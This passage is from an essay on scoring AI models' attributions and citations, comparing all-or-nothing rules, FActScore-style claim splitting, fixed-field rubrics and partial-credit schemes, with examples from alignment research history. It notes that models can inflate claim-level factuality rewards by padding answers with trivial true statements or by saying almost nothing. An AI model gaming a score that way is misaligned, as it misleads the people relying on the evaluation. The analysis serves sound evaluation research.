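A full attribution has several fields, and an all-or-nothing rule has to combine them. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for detecting false citations, do this by multiplication. They compare five fields of a citation with an authoritative record: title (T), authors (A), web address or identifier (U), venue (V) and year (Y). Each field scores 1 if it is consistent with the record and 0 if not:

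$$S = c_T \times c_A \times c_U \times c_V \times c_Y$$

Here $c_T$ is the score for the title, $c_A$ the score for the authors, and so on. A citation is "fake" if any field scores zero, since that makes the product zero, or if no matching record exists. The rule gets stricter as the number of fields grows. If a model gets each field right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only 59% of the time.

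Shi and colleagues count a title as "consistent" only if no content word is added, missing or reordered. They are more lenient about authors, accepting initials and any order of names. If a paper appeared first as a preprint and later in a journal or conference, they accept either venue and a difference of up to two years.

This tolerance is necessary because even a bibliographic fact can have several right values. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, say that every field in a citation has a fixed correct value in publishers' databases, but they still had to build keys that recognise different versions of the same paper. They found both a preprint and a published version for 45% of their papers on quantum computing, but for only 2% of those on AI. AI researchers routinely post preprints, so the 2% figure is almost certainly too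 low, which suggests that automatically built keys will miss many legitimate versions.

This tolerance does not cover every alignment paper. *Corrigibility* passes with either 2014 or 2015. The steering paper by Turner and colleagues first appeared in 2023 and has a version for a 2025 conference, which is just inside the window, but its title changed, so the examiner needs to have found both titles. MIRI's research agenda also changed its title, and the gap between its first release in 2014 and the 2017 anthology is too long for the two-year rule.

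Shi and colleagues apply their own standard somewhat inconsistently. They label a citation as hallucinated if it leaves out a legitimate author, but they instruct their judge to accept a shortened author list if the remaining surnames match. The judge should therefore accept a citation of *Corrigibility* that lists three of its four authors, even though the labelling rule counts it as hallucinated. The judge's final decision also requires only that the title and authors match, so it probably accepts some citations with the wrong venue or year.

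### One label for two different errors

Under the product rule, a citation of *Corrigibility* dated 2009 gets the same label as a citation of an invented paper. A reader can still find the misdated paper and check the credit, which is impossible with the invented one. A test of attribution is supposed to measure what a model knows, and the two errors suggest very different levels of knowledge, even if someone proofreading a bibliography may want to catch both.

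Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured how much this choice matters when comparing citation checkers. Four of the fourteen error types in their benchmark describe a real paper wrongly, for example by giving the wrong venue or a shortened author list. These made up 139 of the 519 false entries in one test set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 checker configurations with these entries counted as hallucinations, and again with any flag on them counted as a false accusation. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for chance:

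| Checker | Wrongly described papers count as hallucinations | Flagging them counts as a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage system (bibtex-updater, then a language model) | 0.941 | 0.668 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.738 | 0.688 |

The two-stage system leads by a wide margin under one definition and comes second under the other, and 16 of the 20 configurations changed rank. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so both checkers' scores are probably too high. The reversal is more trustworthy, because it comes from scoring the same verdicts in two ways. The two-stage system flagged 99% of the wrongly described papers and bibtex-updater flagged 60%, so whether the extra flags are a strength or a fault depends on the definition.

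Conferences haven't agreed on a definition of a hallucinated reference either. Kim and colleagues report that ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, told its area chairs to count a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. It excluded real but incorrect venues, swapped author lists and a few missing authors. ICLR 2026 grouped nonexistent documents with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without review but did not define them. A wrong venue that ICML would not count as a hallucination could therefore put a paper at risk at another conference.

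### Marks for the three answers

Answer A credits activation addition to Turner and co-authors "at NeurIPS 2022". If the question asks only who introduced the technique and the key lists only names, A gets full marks under SimpleQA Verified, because the grader ignores the false venue and year. The original SimpleQA grader might fail A for containing incorrect information, but only if the judge detects that the work never appeared at NeurIPS. If the key also lists a 2023 preprint, A contradicts it and gets zero. The product rule classes A as fake, because the false venue alone reduces the score to zero. A is mostly right, but no version of this approach can give it partial marks.

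Answer B says that Kenneth Li and co-authors invented activation steering. An examiner who knows the field would drop the question, because the answer depends on what "activation steering" means. If the examiner keeps the question and lists Subramani or Turner as the key, B gets zero. That mark is defensible if the term has its broad meaning, but a response that named someone with no connection to steering would also get zero.

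Answer C says that Russell coined "AI alignment" in 2014. The examiner should drop this question too, since no document settles it. But the question could well pass a SimpleQA-style check, because two trainers who searched for the term's origin might both find the recollection that credits Russell. Their answers would then match, and C would get full marks.

### Dropping questions or narrowing them

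The main objection is that dropping every disputed question would remove much of the history of a young field. Vendrow and colleagues removed about 6% of the questions they sampled from six mathematics benchmarks (76 of 1,312), but about 26% of those from three reading comprehension benchmarks (193 of 750). Most of the problems in reading comprehension came from questions so open-ended that nobody could easily list every acceptable answer. "Who introduced this idea?" is more like those questions than like arithmetic, so an attribution test might lose at least as large a share. The loss would also fall mainly on the most discussed ideas. Corrigibility, AI alignment, activation steering, superposition and mechanistic interpretability would all be at risk if the examiner only asked who introduced them.

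Defenders can reply that the examiner should narrow such questions instead of dropping them, as SimpleQA's trainers did with "which city". This works better than the objection suggests:

| Broad question | Narrower question | Key | What the narrower question leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who introduced corrigibility? | Who suggested the word "corrigibility" for the concept MIRI was discussing? | Robert Miles | who had the idea and who formalised it |
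| Who invented activation steering? | Whose 2023 paper introduced Inference-Time Intervention? | Kenneth Li and colleagues | the work of 2020 and 2022 |
| Who started mechanistic interpretability? | Who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability"? | Chris Olah | earlier research on language models |
| Who coined "AI alignment"? | In what year did MIRI's agenda drafts switch from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI"? | 2014 | who supplied the word |

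Each of these has one answer that the examiner can support with evidence. Together they would make a reasonable test of who wrote or named what.

A narrowed question has to be worded precisely. Most informed people would answer "Which 2015 paper introduced the term 'corrigibility'?" with *Corrigibility*, but that paper was already public in 2014, and Miles had suggested the word before that. "Which paper presented at a 2015 AAAI workshop first set out corrigibility formally?" avoids both problems but gives away more of the answer. In some cases no rewording is enough. An examiner can ask who used "superposition" in a particular paper, but not who first described the phenomenon, because people disagree about which early work counts.

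The last column of the table shows the more serious drawback, because in the first two rows it contains most of the information an alignment researcher would want a model to have. A model that would credit Miles with inventing the whole concept of corrigibility and one that would credit him only with suggesting the word will both answer "Robert Miles" and get full marks.

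## The case for marking each claim separately

Answer A names the right people but gives the wrong venue and year, and the product rule treats it like a citation of an invented paper. Marking each claim separately avoids this. The marker breaks the answer into short statements, checks each one and reports the share that are true. The result can show that a model correctly identifies who introduced activation addition but not when or where the work appeared.

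### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the best-known version of this method. They wanted to mark long answers, in which a single sentence often mixes truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences were mixed. An all-or-nothing rule would fail every mixed sentence, while a "partly supported" label would leave each rater to decide how much support is enough. Min and colleagues mark smaller units instead, in three steps:

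1. Split the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. Compare each claim with a chosen source and label it supported or not supported.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$, and a source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

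Here $|A_y|$ is the number of claims, and the bracketed term is 1 if the source supports claim $a$ and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answers. Because this average excludes abstentions, Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims per answer.

In the original test, three models wrote biographies of 183 people. Hired annotators corrected lists of claims that a language model had drafted, and a second group discarded irrelevant claims and checked the rest against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These models are obsolete, but many later tools follow the same procedure.

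Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the process with language models. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the automatic version with open models and rescored ten of the original systems. Their scores correlated above 0.99 with those from both original automatic setups, and the ranking was the same except that one original setup reversed the top two systems. But the absolute scores were much lower. GPT-4 scored 50%, compared with 73% and 60% in the original setups. The method therefore ranks models fairly well, but a statement such as "half the claims were true" means little without the names of the splitter, the checker and the source.

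A checker can also rank models well while marking many claims wrongly. When Min and colleagues compared automatic checkers, ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, but most of its errors favoured the models, which inflated the totals. A weaker checker made errors in both directions, and its totals were often closer to the human ones because the errors cancelled out. Errors that cancel out are acceptable when comparing models over thousands of claims, but not when an examiner has to mark one answer.

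### Three assumptions and the hard cases

FActScore depends on three assumptions:

- Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim matters equally.
- Statements in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy these assumptions reasonably well. Even so, five of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims they examined were subjective, and another came from a Wikipedia article that contradicted itself. They say the method isn't suitable for debatable facts or sources that often conflict, and much of the history of alignment research involves both.

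Answer C, which says that Stuart Russell coined "AI alignment" in 2014, violates the assumption about disputes. It splits into "Russell coined the term" and "the term dates from 2014". The evidence on the first claim conflicts, and splitting the answer isolates that dispute without settling it, so C gets credit for one claim or both, depending on the source and the checker.

Equal weighting fails on an answer such as "Activation addition was introduced by Kenneth Li and co-authors in a 2023 preprint". A marker could split this into four claims: Li introduced the method, the work had several authors, it was a preprint, and it dates from 2023. Only the claim about Li is false, so the answer scores 75%. Answer A, split the same way, scores 50% even though it names the right person. An examiner can give the claim about the originator more weight, but that is a form of partial credit, and the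 examiner must decide how much more weight to give.

Conflicting sources are also common. The versions of the activation addition paper differ on whether the method is state of the art, so the verdict on that claim depends on which version the checker reads. Min and colleagues partly avoid this problem by checking whether a named source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general, but the verdict then depends on the source chosen. If the source is the popular guide that credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, the checker will mark that mistake as supported.

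FActScore handles multi-origin ideas better. The answer "Turner's group and, independently, Kenneth Li's group" gets full marks as long as the source covers both groups, whereas a grader using a key that lists only Turner might fail it. But "Turner's group" alone also gets full marks, because FActScore measures precision and so never penalises an answer for leaving out an originator.

Answer B shows another limit of separate marking. It says that Li and co-authors invented activation steering, which overstates what Li's group did. The only natural split is into "Li invented activation steering" and "Li had co-authors", and the first claim still contains the whole overstatement. Separate marking works best when an answer mixes true and false details, as A does.

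### Several scores for answer A

Answer A reads "Activation addition was introduced by Alexander Turner and co-authors at NeurIPS 2022." A marker who splits it into author, co-authors, venue and year will find two of the four claims true. If the marker regards "and co-authors" as too trivial to count, only one of three is true. Other splits are just as easy to defend:

| Claims after splitting | Supported | Score |
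|---|---|---|
| the whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| author, venue, year | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| author, co-authors, venue, year | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| author, co-authors, "NeurIPS 2022" as one event | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| author, co-authors, venue, year, "Turner is a person", "activation addition exists" | 4 of 6 | 67% |

The answer and the facts are the same in every row. If the model had named all six of the original version's authors, six of its eight claims would be true and it would score 75%, even though the venue and year would still be wrong. A wrong date therefore tends to lower an equal-weight score less when a paper has many authors.

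Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that splitting has no clear endpoint. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim for each state, but it can also be split further, into claims as basic as "California exists". Existing tools split to very different degrees. In a comparison on 396 chatbot answers, Metropolitansky and Larson checked 7,420 claims extracted by VeriScore, which keeps only claims it classifies as verifiable, and 27,717 extracted by DnD.

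Models can also raise their scores by adding easy true statements. If A included sixteen more sentences about neural networks, each making one correct but irrelevant claim, its score would rise from 50% to 90%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found real examples when they retested five training methods meant to make models more accurate. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, said it had no information and then described what garden designers do. It received 0.93, out of a maximum just under 1, on the part of its reward that measures factual support. VeriScore also credited near-duplicates, such as two statements that the same person was a community leader. For every model that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general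 questions.

A model can also earn high precision by saying almost nothing. In the same tests, the model with the highest precision on biographies gave answers averaging three words. Some tools counter this by also measuring recall against a target number of supported claims, but Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of target could move the combined score by more than 0.1 on identical answers. The examiner in an attribution test can do better by measuring recall against the originators listed in the key.

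Splitting can also change what a claim means. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence calling someone named Miller the architect of an immigration policy. A checker given the extracted claim "Miller has been described as an architect" may find a page about a different Miller who designs buildings and mark the claim as supported. A person's exact role is easy to lose in this way. Suppose a model writes that Robert Miles suggested the name "corrigibility" for a concept MIRI was already discussing. A careless splitter might extract "Robert Miles came up with corrigibility", which credits Miles with the concept as well as the name.

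### Three attempts to split answers better

Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify to reduce the loss of meaning. It uses a language model in three stages. The selection stage removes anything unverifiable. The disambiguation stage checks whether readers would probably agree on what the sentence means, and drops the whole sentence if they wouldn't. The decomposition stage splits the remaining text and adds missing context in square brackets.

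The source text supported 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted from the chatbot answers, about the same as for VeriScore. Claimify was much better at capturing what was in the text, correctly including or leaving out 88% of individual pieces of information, compared with 65% for VeriScore. Its advantage on context was small. When Metropolitansky and Larson restored as much context as possible to each claim and checked it again with Google results, the verdict was reversed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 12% to 13% of the other tools'. Dropping unclear sentences suits fact-checking better than an exam. If Claimify treated the broad and narrow meanings of "activation steering" as an ambiguity it couldn't resolve, answer B would get no mark.

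Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, scores the split itself and uses the scores as rewards to train a splitting model. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims, taken together, support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports. Semantic entropy measures how distinct the claims are, by grouping claims that imply one another and calculating

$$-\sum_{G} P(G) \log P(G)$$

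where $P(G)$ is the share of claims in group $G$. Four distinct claims give log 4, or about 1.39. If three of the four paraphrase each other, the value falls to 0.56, and an answer left whole scores zero. This discourages both repetition and trivial additions such as "activation addition exists", which follows from the claim about Turner. It does nothing about padding in the original answer, because a faithful split has to keep it.

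Huang's classifier for these judgements was 99% accurate on test data generated the same way as its training data. On two standard datasets for judging whether one text implies another, its accuracy was 83% and 72%, while the best existing model, which had trained on those datasets, reached 95% and 94%. The 99% figure therefore probably overstates how well the classifier would do on unfamiliar text such as alignment attributions.

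*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is the most relevant of the three to attribution. It represents a fact as a base statement with a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as time and place as qualifiers. The checker receives the whole fact as context but marks the base and each qualifier separately, and it counts repeated units only once. For answer A, the base might be "Turner and co-authors introduced activation addition", with "venue: NeurIPS" and "time: 2022" as qualifiers. A would then score one out of three, whereas it would score zero if the checker treated the sentence as a single claim.

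Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies from the FActScore data, running each tool with five language models in turn. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by 8.7 to 9.0. When they marked each TriQua fact as a single unit, the gap grew to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. Marking qualifiers separately therefore helps modestly, but the comparison favours fine splitting because the human scores count atomic claims.

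Splitting didn't help when the task was to give one verdict on a short claim with the evidence supplied. Checking the claim whole gave the best overall results, with F-scores of 86.2 and 87.6 for two checking models, compared with 85.9 and 83.5 for TriQua. A short claim contains few errors to find, while splitting it creates several chances to introduce one, and the whole claim is rejected if any part is wrongly rejected. Most attributions are about this short. Splitting them helps show which part is wrong, but an examiner who only wants a pass or a fail may do better checking them whole.

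### Marking a fixed list of fields

An examiner who knows what a full attribution contains can decide in advance to mark the author, work, venue and year, and doesn't need a model to split each answer into claims. Every answer is then scored out of the same total, and padding adds nothing to the score. The phrase "and co-authors" counts only if the rubric has a field for it.

Rao and Callison-Burch did this for the bibliographic records of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some papers were highly cited, some had few citations, and the rest were from 2025 or 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, each paper's title and first author (or both authors, if there were two) and asked for a complete record. They then marked nine fields: entry type, author, title,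 year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI (a permanent identifier for a document).

Each field received one of six labels. "Not applicable" covered cases such as a preprint with no volume number, and those fields didn't count. The other five labels had these shares of the 23,103 fields that did:

| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | matches the key | 83.6% |
| Missing | in the key but not in the model's record | 10.1% |
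| Partially correct | overlaps with the key, such as a title without its subtitle | 3.5% |
| Fabricated | has no identifiable source | 1.8% |
| Substituted | belongs to a different paper | 1.0% |

These labels distinguish errors that a single mark would merge. For example, a fabricated volume number could mislead a reader in a way that a missing one would not. Accuracy also varied with how well known the paper was, from 92.7% of fields correct for highly cited papers to 65.0% for recent ones. Newer models have replaced all three, so these percentages are probably out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

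Although 83.6% of fields were correct, only 50.9% of the 2,793 records were correct in every field. This is higher than it would be if errors fell at random. The average record had about 8.3 scored fields, and if each had an independent 83.6% chance of being right, the share of perfect records would be

$$0.836^{8.3} \approx 0.23$$

So errors cluster, and more than twice as many records are perfect as we would expect by chance. This is partly because some papers are harder than others. Repeating the calculation separately for the highly cited, little-cited and recent papers raises the expected share of perfect records to about 30%, so most of the gap remains.

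Rao and Callison-Burch describe two ways a record can be wrong. In wholesale substitution, the model returns the details of a different paper, so several fields are wrong together. GPT-5, for example, replaced one paper on urinary tract cancer with another by the same first author from the same year. In an isolated error, the model finds the right paper but gets a detail wrong. Gemini, for example, gave the pages of a well-known 2012 paper as 539–547 instead of 548–556.

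Of the 1,372 records with any error, 895 had just one or two wrong fields, and only 14 met the strict definition of wholesale substitution, with at least three fields from another paper. The other 463 had three or more errors of mixed kinds, including 23 for which the model returned no usable record. Strict substitution is therefore too rare to explain the clustering. But the 895 records with one or two wrong fields can contain at most 1,790 of the roughly 3,800 wrong fields, so the remaining 477 records, about a sixth of the total, must contain more than half of all the errors.

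Separate marks can count one mistake several times. If a model retrieves the wrong paper, the venue, year, pages and DOI will probably all be wrong for the same reason. Answer A may be a small example, since one mistake, placing the work at NeurIPS 2022, would explain both the wrong venue and the wrong year. A score of two out of four doesn't necessarily mean that the model made two independent mistakes.

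A loose rubric can hide errors in the author field. About 91% of records passed when Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt had already supplied, but 80% passed when they required every author's surname. In a third of the records that failed only the stricter test, the model had found the right paper but shortened the list of authors. A test of who deserves credit probably needs the stricter version, or at least separate fields for the first author and the co-authors.

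### Keys that accept several versions

Grading a fixed list of fields still requires an answer key that covers different versions of the same work. Rao and Callison-Burch searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works, for each paper's preprint, conference and journal versions. They retrieved a record for each version and marked a field correct if it matched any of those records. A model that cites the preprint of a journal article therefore loses no marks, provided the key includes the preprint.

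Matching each field separately can give credit to a response that mixes two versions of a paper. Suppose a key for *Corrigibility* lists both the 2014 release and the 2015 workshop paper. The response "AAAI workshop, 2014" takes its venue from one version and its year from the other, so both fields match the key even though no such version exists. An examiner can prevent this by finding the version that best matches the whole response and marking every field against it. This may be too strict if the question asks only for an approximate date.

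The key also has to be complete. Simple matching rules settled 93.6% of the fields that Rao and Callison-Burch scored, and a language model judged the rest. A human relabelled 521 of those harder fields and disagreed with the judge on 102. In 29 of these cases, the answer had a preprint's DOI where the key had the published version's, or the reverse. The judge labelled these DOIs as belonging to a different paper, while the human labelled them partially correct. Listing both DOIs in the key would have removed these disagreements, assuming the judge follows the key.

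For alignment research, much of this work would have to be done by hand. Rao and Callison-Burch kept only preprint, conference and journal versions, so their procedure would miss the May 2023 forum post about activation addition.

### How reliable is an automatic "unsupported"?

When the key doesn't cover a claim, many tools search the web for evidence and ask a language model to compare the claim with it. VeriScore works this way, and Amatya and colleagues audited its labels. Two of them independently read 300 claims, drawn evenly from six models, and the evidence for each claim, without seeing the automatic labels. They marked a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it.

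The two annotators gave the same label to 78% of the claims they both rated, with a kappa of 0.50, so the task was hard for people too. On the 203 claims where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, even though they counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. For the other 35% of the "unsupported" labels, both annotators thought the evidence supported the claim.

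This could change scores a great deal. VeriScore gave the untrained base model in the study a precision of 35% on biographies. If the audit's rates held for every claim, the corrected figure would be about 57%. This estimate is rough because the rates come only from claims the annotators agreed on, and Amatya and colleagues balanced the sample by label instead of drawing it at random. But the direction of the error is clear enough that a "supported" label deserves much more trust than an "unsupported" one.

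The choice of evidence mattered at least as much. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that gave long answers, and the ranking changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Most of the others were presumably details the articles didn't mention.

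Obscure but true attributions are the most prone to this kind of error. For example, a web search might miss the Facebook comment in which Miles suggested the word "corrigibility", and a model that correctly credits him could lose a mark. A popular mistake is more likely to be marked correct, because pages that repeat it are easy to find. The audit tested whether VeriScore reads evidence correctly, but a checker that does so can still give the wrong mark if the evidence it finds is bad. An attribution test should therefore store the evidence for each claim in its key, including forum posts and comments, so that the checker doesn't have to find it.

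## The case for partial credit

Marking each field separately shows which parts of an attribution are right, but an examiner who wants to rank models still has to combine those marks into one score. Partial credit does this by giving each answer a fraction of the full marks, based on how much of it is right.

Suppose a question asks who introduced activation addition, and where and when. One model correctly credits Turner and co-authors but gives the wrong venue and year, NeurIPS 2022. Another invents the name, the venue and the year. All-or-nothing marking gives both zero, although the first model knows more and should score higher. It also hides a model's progress from inventing everything to knowing the author, because the score stays at zero until the venue and year are right too.

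### Vague answers and partly false ones

An answer can fall short of full marks because it is vague or because part of it is false. MIRI announced the release of *Corrigibility* on 18 October 2014. If a question asks for the date, "2014" is true but vague, while "17 October 2014" is more specific but gets the day wrong. The second answer may well reflect more knowledge, since the month is right, but a reader can't tell which part of it to distrust. The two kinds of answer need different grading rules, and most published schemes cover only one of them.

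Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, devised a rule for vague answers called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". The answer key is a list of correct answers ordered from most to least detailed. The marker finds the most detailed entry that the response matches. If that is entry $i$, the response scores

$$\exp(-\lambda(i-1))$$

and if it matches nothing, it scores zero. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly the score falls as answers get vaguer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a key for the release of *Corrigibility* would work like this:

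| Level | Entry in the key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 October 2014 | 1 |
| 2 | October 2014 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2014 | 0.37 |

The formula covers vagueness but not error because the level is the only thing that varies in it. "17 October 2014" contradicts the day in the key and is too specific to match the coarser entries, so it scores zero, the same as "1997" or "I don't know". (The software can be more lenient than this. It counts a match when enough words overlap, and "17 October 2014" overlaps heavily with "October 2014", so a low threshold would let the wrong day through at level 2.)

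Yona and colleagues added coarser answers to 12,452 existing questions and tested two models from Google's PaLM 2 family. When the models answered normally, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models tended to give specific answers even when these were wrong. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept only what they had in common, the gain was nearly 20 points. Ordinary accuracy fell steeply for obscure subjects, while accuracy with coarser answers levelled off. The models are obsolete, but the finding is relevant to alignment, where many attributions are obscure and a model may be able to say roughly when an idea appeared but not who had it.

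GRANOLA works better for dates than for people. In the dataset, the answer key for who wrote one play goes from "Elmer Rice" to "an American playwright" to "a playwright". An equivalent key for corrigibility might go from "Robert Miles" to "an AI safety researcher", which anyone could guess from the question. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that coarser answers are easier to guess. An examiner could reduce the problem by leaving out any answer that also fits the other serious candidates.

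### Fitting detail to confidence

Ideally, a model would give as much detail as it can support and no more. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to do this. For dates and places of birth and death, they sampled 20 responses to each question and found the most detailed value that at least 16 of them agreed on. They trained the model to answer with the year if the responses named different days but the same year, and usually to say "I don't know" if the responses agreed on nothing.

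Their scoring rule, unlike GRANOLA, penalises errors. A wrong answer scores −1, an abstention scores 0, and a correct answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on how much uncertainty it removes. For a date that narrows the answer to an interval of $\Omega$ years, the score is

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/\Omega)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

This scale gives 1 for the exact day and 0 for an answer accurate only to within a millennium. A correct month earns about 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18.

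The penalty greatly changes when a model should guess. Suppose a model assigns 100% probability to the year and a lower probability to its best guess for the day. Under GRANOLA with the three levels above, it should name the day if that guess has a probability above 37%, because a wrong day loses only the 0.37 that the year would have earned. Under Ellinger and Groh's rule, the probability must be above 77%.

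Training improved the score on dates for all four models. Ministral 3 3B went from −0.24 to 0.30. On places, three models improved and the largest, Gemma 4 31B, got slightly worse. Cutting every date down to the year, a cruder method, raised Ministral's accuracy from 38% to 75% but its score only to 0.15. Gemma scored higher on dates with this method than with training (0.30 against 0.16), so it isn't clear that the benefit of training extends to stronger models.

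Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on kinds of question they had not trained on, including "Who is the author of [X]?", which is the closest to attribution. Accuracy rose by 11 to 33 points. They then compared each model's answers before and after training, ranking correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors. The three smaller models did better after training, but Gemma did worse, mostly because it had replaced abstentions with wrong answers. Generic answers such as "an author" beat every model's answers more often than they lost to them, both before and after training. Giving credit for coarse answers therefore risks rewarding a nearly empty answer over a serious attempt.

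Agreement between samples also measures how confident the model is, not whether its answer is correct. A model that has learned a popular mistake may repeat it in all 20 samples, and this method would train it to keep giving that answer in full detail.

### Weights for partly false answers

For partly false answers, the simplest rule gives each field a weight and adds up the weights of the correct fields. An examiner might give 0.6 to the person, 0.2 to the venue and 0.2 to the year:

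$$S = 0.6\,c_P + 0.2\,c_V + 0.2\,c_Y$$

Each $c$ is 1 if the field is right and 0 if it is wrong or missing. Answer A scores 0.6. "Activation addition was introduced by Kenneth Li and co-authors in a 2023 preprint" scores 0.4, because only the venue and year are right. Equal weighting of atomic claims, as in FActScore, reverses the order of these two answers.

The ranking depends on the weights. With 0.4 for the person and 0.3 each for the venue and year, A drops to 0.4 and the answer crediting Li rises to 0.6. A scores higher only if the person carries more than half the total weight. An examiner who thinks even 0.4 is too generous for an answer crediting the wrong people can count the venue and year only when the person is right, which reduces that answer's score to zero.

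The examiner could also give part of the marks for a year that is nearly right. If an answer that is one year out earns half the marks for the year, A rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Unlike the two-year allowance in *CiteAudit*, this rewards a wrong year, since no version of the activation addition paper dates from 2022.

I would be cautious about near-miss marks for two reasons.

In a young field, one year can decide who came first. Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors in 2022, so accepting 2022 as a near miss for Turner's group's later work obscures which came first. Near-miss marks also reward false precision. A model that can only place a paper in the early 2020s does best by guessing 2022, which earns half marks if the correct year is 2021 or 2023. Under GRANOLA, it would get some credit for answering "the early 2020s".

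The weighted rule also doesn't penalize made-up details. "Alexander Turner and co-authors", with no venue or year, scores 0.6, the same as A, which gets both of those fields wrong. Deducting 0.1 for each false field would lower A to 0.4 and leave the shorter answer at 0.6. A model would then gain on average from guessing a venue only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. With a deduction of 0.2, it would need more than a one-in-two chance.

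Answer B says that Li and co-authors invented activation steering, and it gives no venue or year that could earn separate marks. The examiner could split the mark for the person, giving 0.3 for naming a genuine contributor and 0.3 for describing their role correctly. B would earn only the first 0.3. Weights don't help much with answer C, because the difficulty there is how to share credit among disputed originators.

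### Published weights for references

Medical researchers have published schemes of this kind for references. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues, 2024) counts penalty points, so a higher score is worse. Errors in the title, journal, authors and DOI add 2 points each. Errors in the date and web link add 1 point each, as does irrelevance to the question, for a maximum of 11. The researchers surveyed two librarians and 23 physicians before choosing the items and weights.

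In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026) simplified this to one point each for the title, authors, journal, year and DOI. They wanted to test open requests for literature, in which the user doesn't say which details to include.

The schemes differ in how they rank partly false references. The table gives the share of the marks that each reference would lose:

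| Scheme | Right authors, wrong venue and year | Wrong authors, all else right | Everything invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aljamaan and colleagues | 27% | 18% | 91% to 100% |
| De Caro and colleagues | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Person 0.6, venue 0.2, year 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Product rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both medical schemes penalize a reference less for wrong authors than for a wrong venue and year. That is reasonable if the aim is to help a doctor find a paper, since the title and DOI are enough. But a test of who deserves credit should penalize wrong authors more than a wrong venue and year.

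Some published references pair a real title with the wrong authors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for invented references in published computing education research and confirmed 30. Of these, 13 appeared to be entirely fabricated. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least some false authors. One gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a real paper but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. That reference would lose only 2 of the 11 points under the scheme from Aljamaan and colleagues.

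### Variants that deserve full marks

Before deducting anything, a marker has to check that a mismatch with the key is really an error. Denny and colleagues automatically matched references to publication records, flagged those whose authors seemed not to match, and classified 828 of them by hand:

| What the coders found | References |
|---|---|
| The database had garbled a reference that was correct in the published paper | 229 |
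| A genuine error in the authors, usually a missing name | 225 |
| A valid variant of a real reference | 188 |
| A committee or working group report, which people cite in many formats | 150 |
| A typo or similar slip | 22 |
| An unusual substitute for "et al." | 14 |

Only 27% had a genuine error in the author list. A program that deducted marks for every mismatch would have been wrong about most of the rest. The share would differ in a test of language models, but the alignment literature has many of the same problems, such as names with two spellings and author lists that changed between versions.

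A sensible rubric would therefore give full marks for a valid variant, deduct a little for a missing co-author, and deduct more for a false one. Denny and colleagues similarly don't count an incomplete reference as hallucinated if the details it gives are correct. Aljamaan and colleagues, by contrast, deduct the same 2 points for one missing author as for an entirely invented author list.

### AA-Omniscience and its partial grade

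Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions in which the judge can mark an answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

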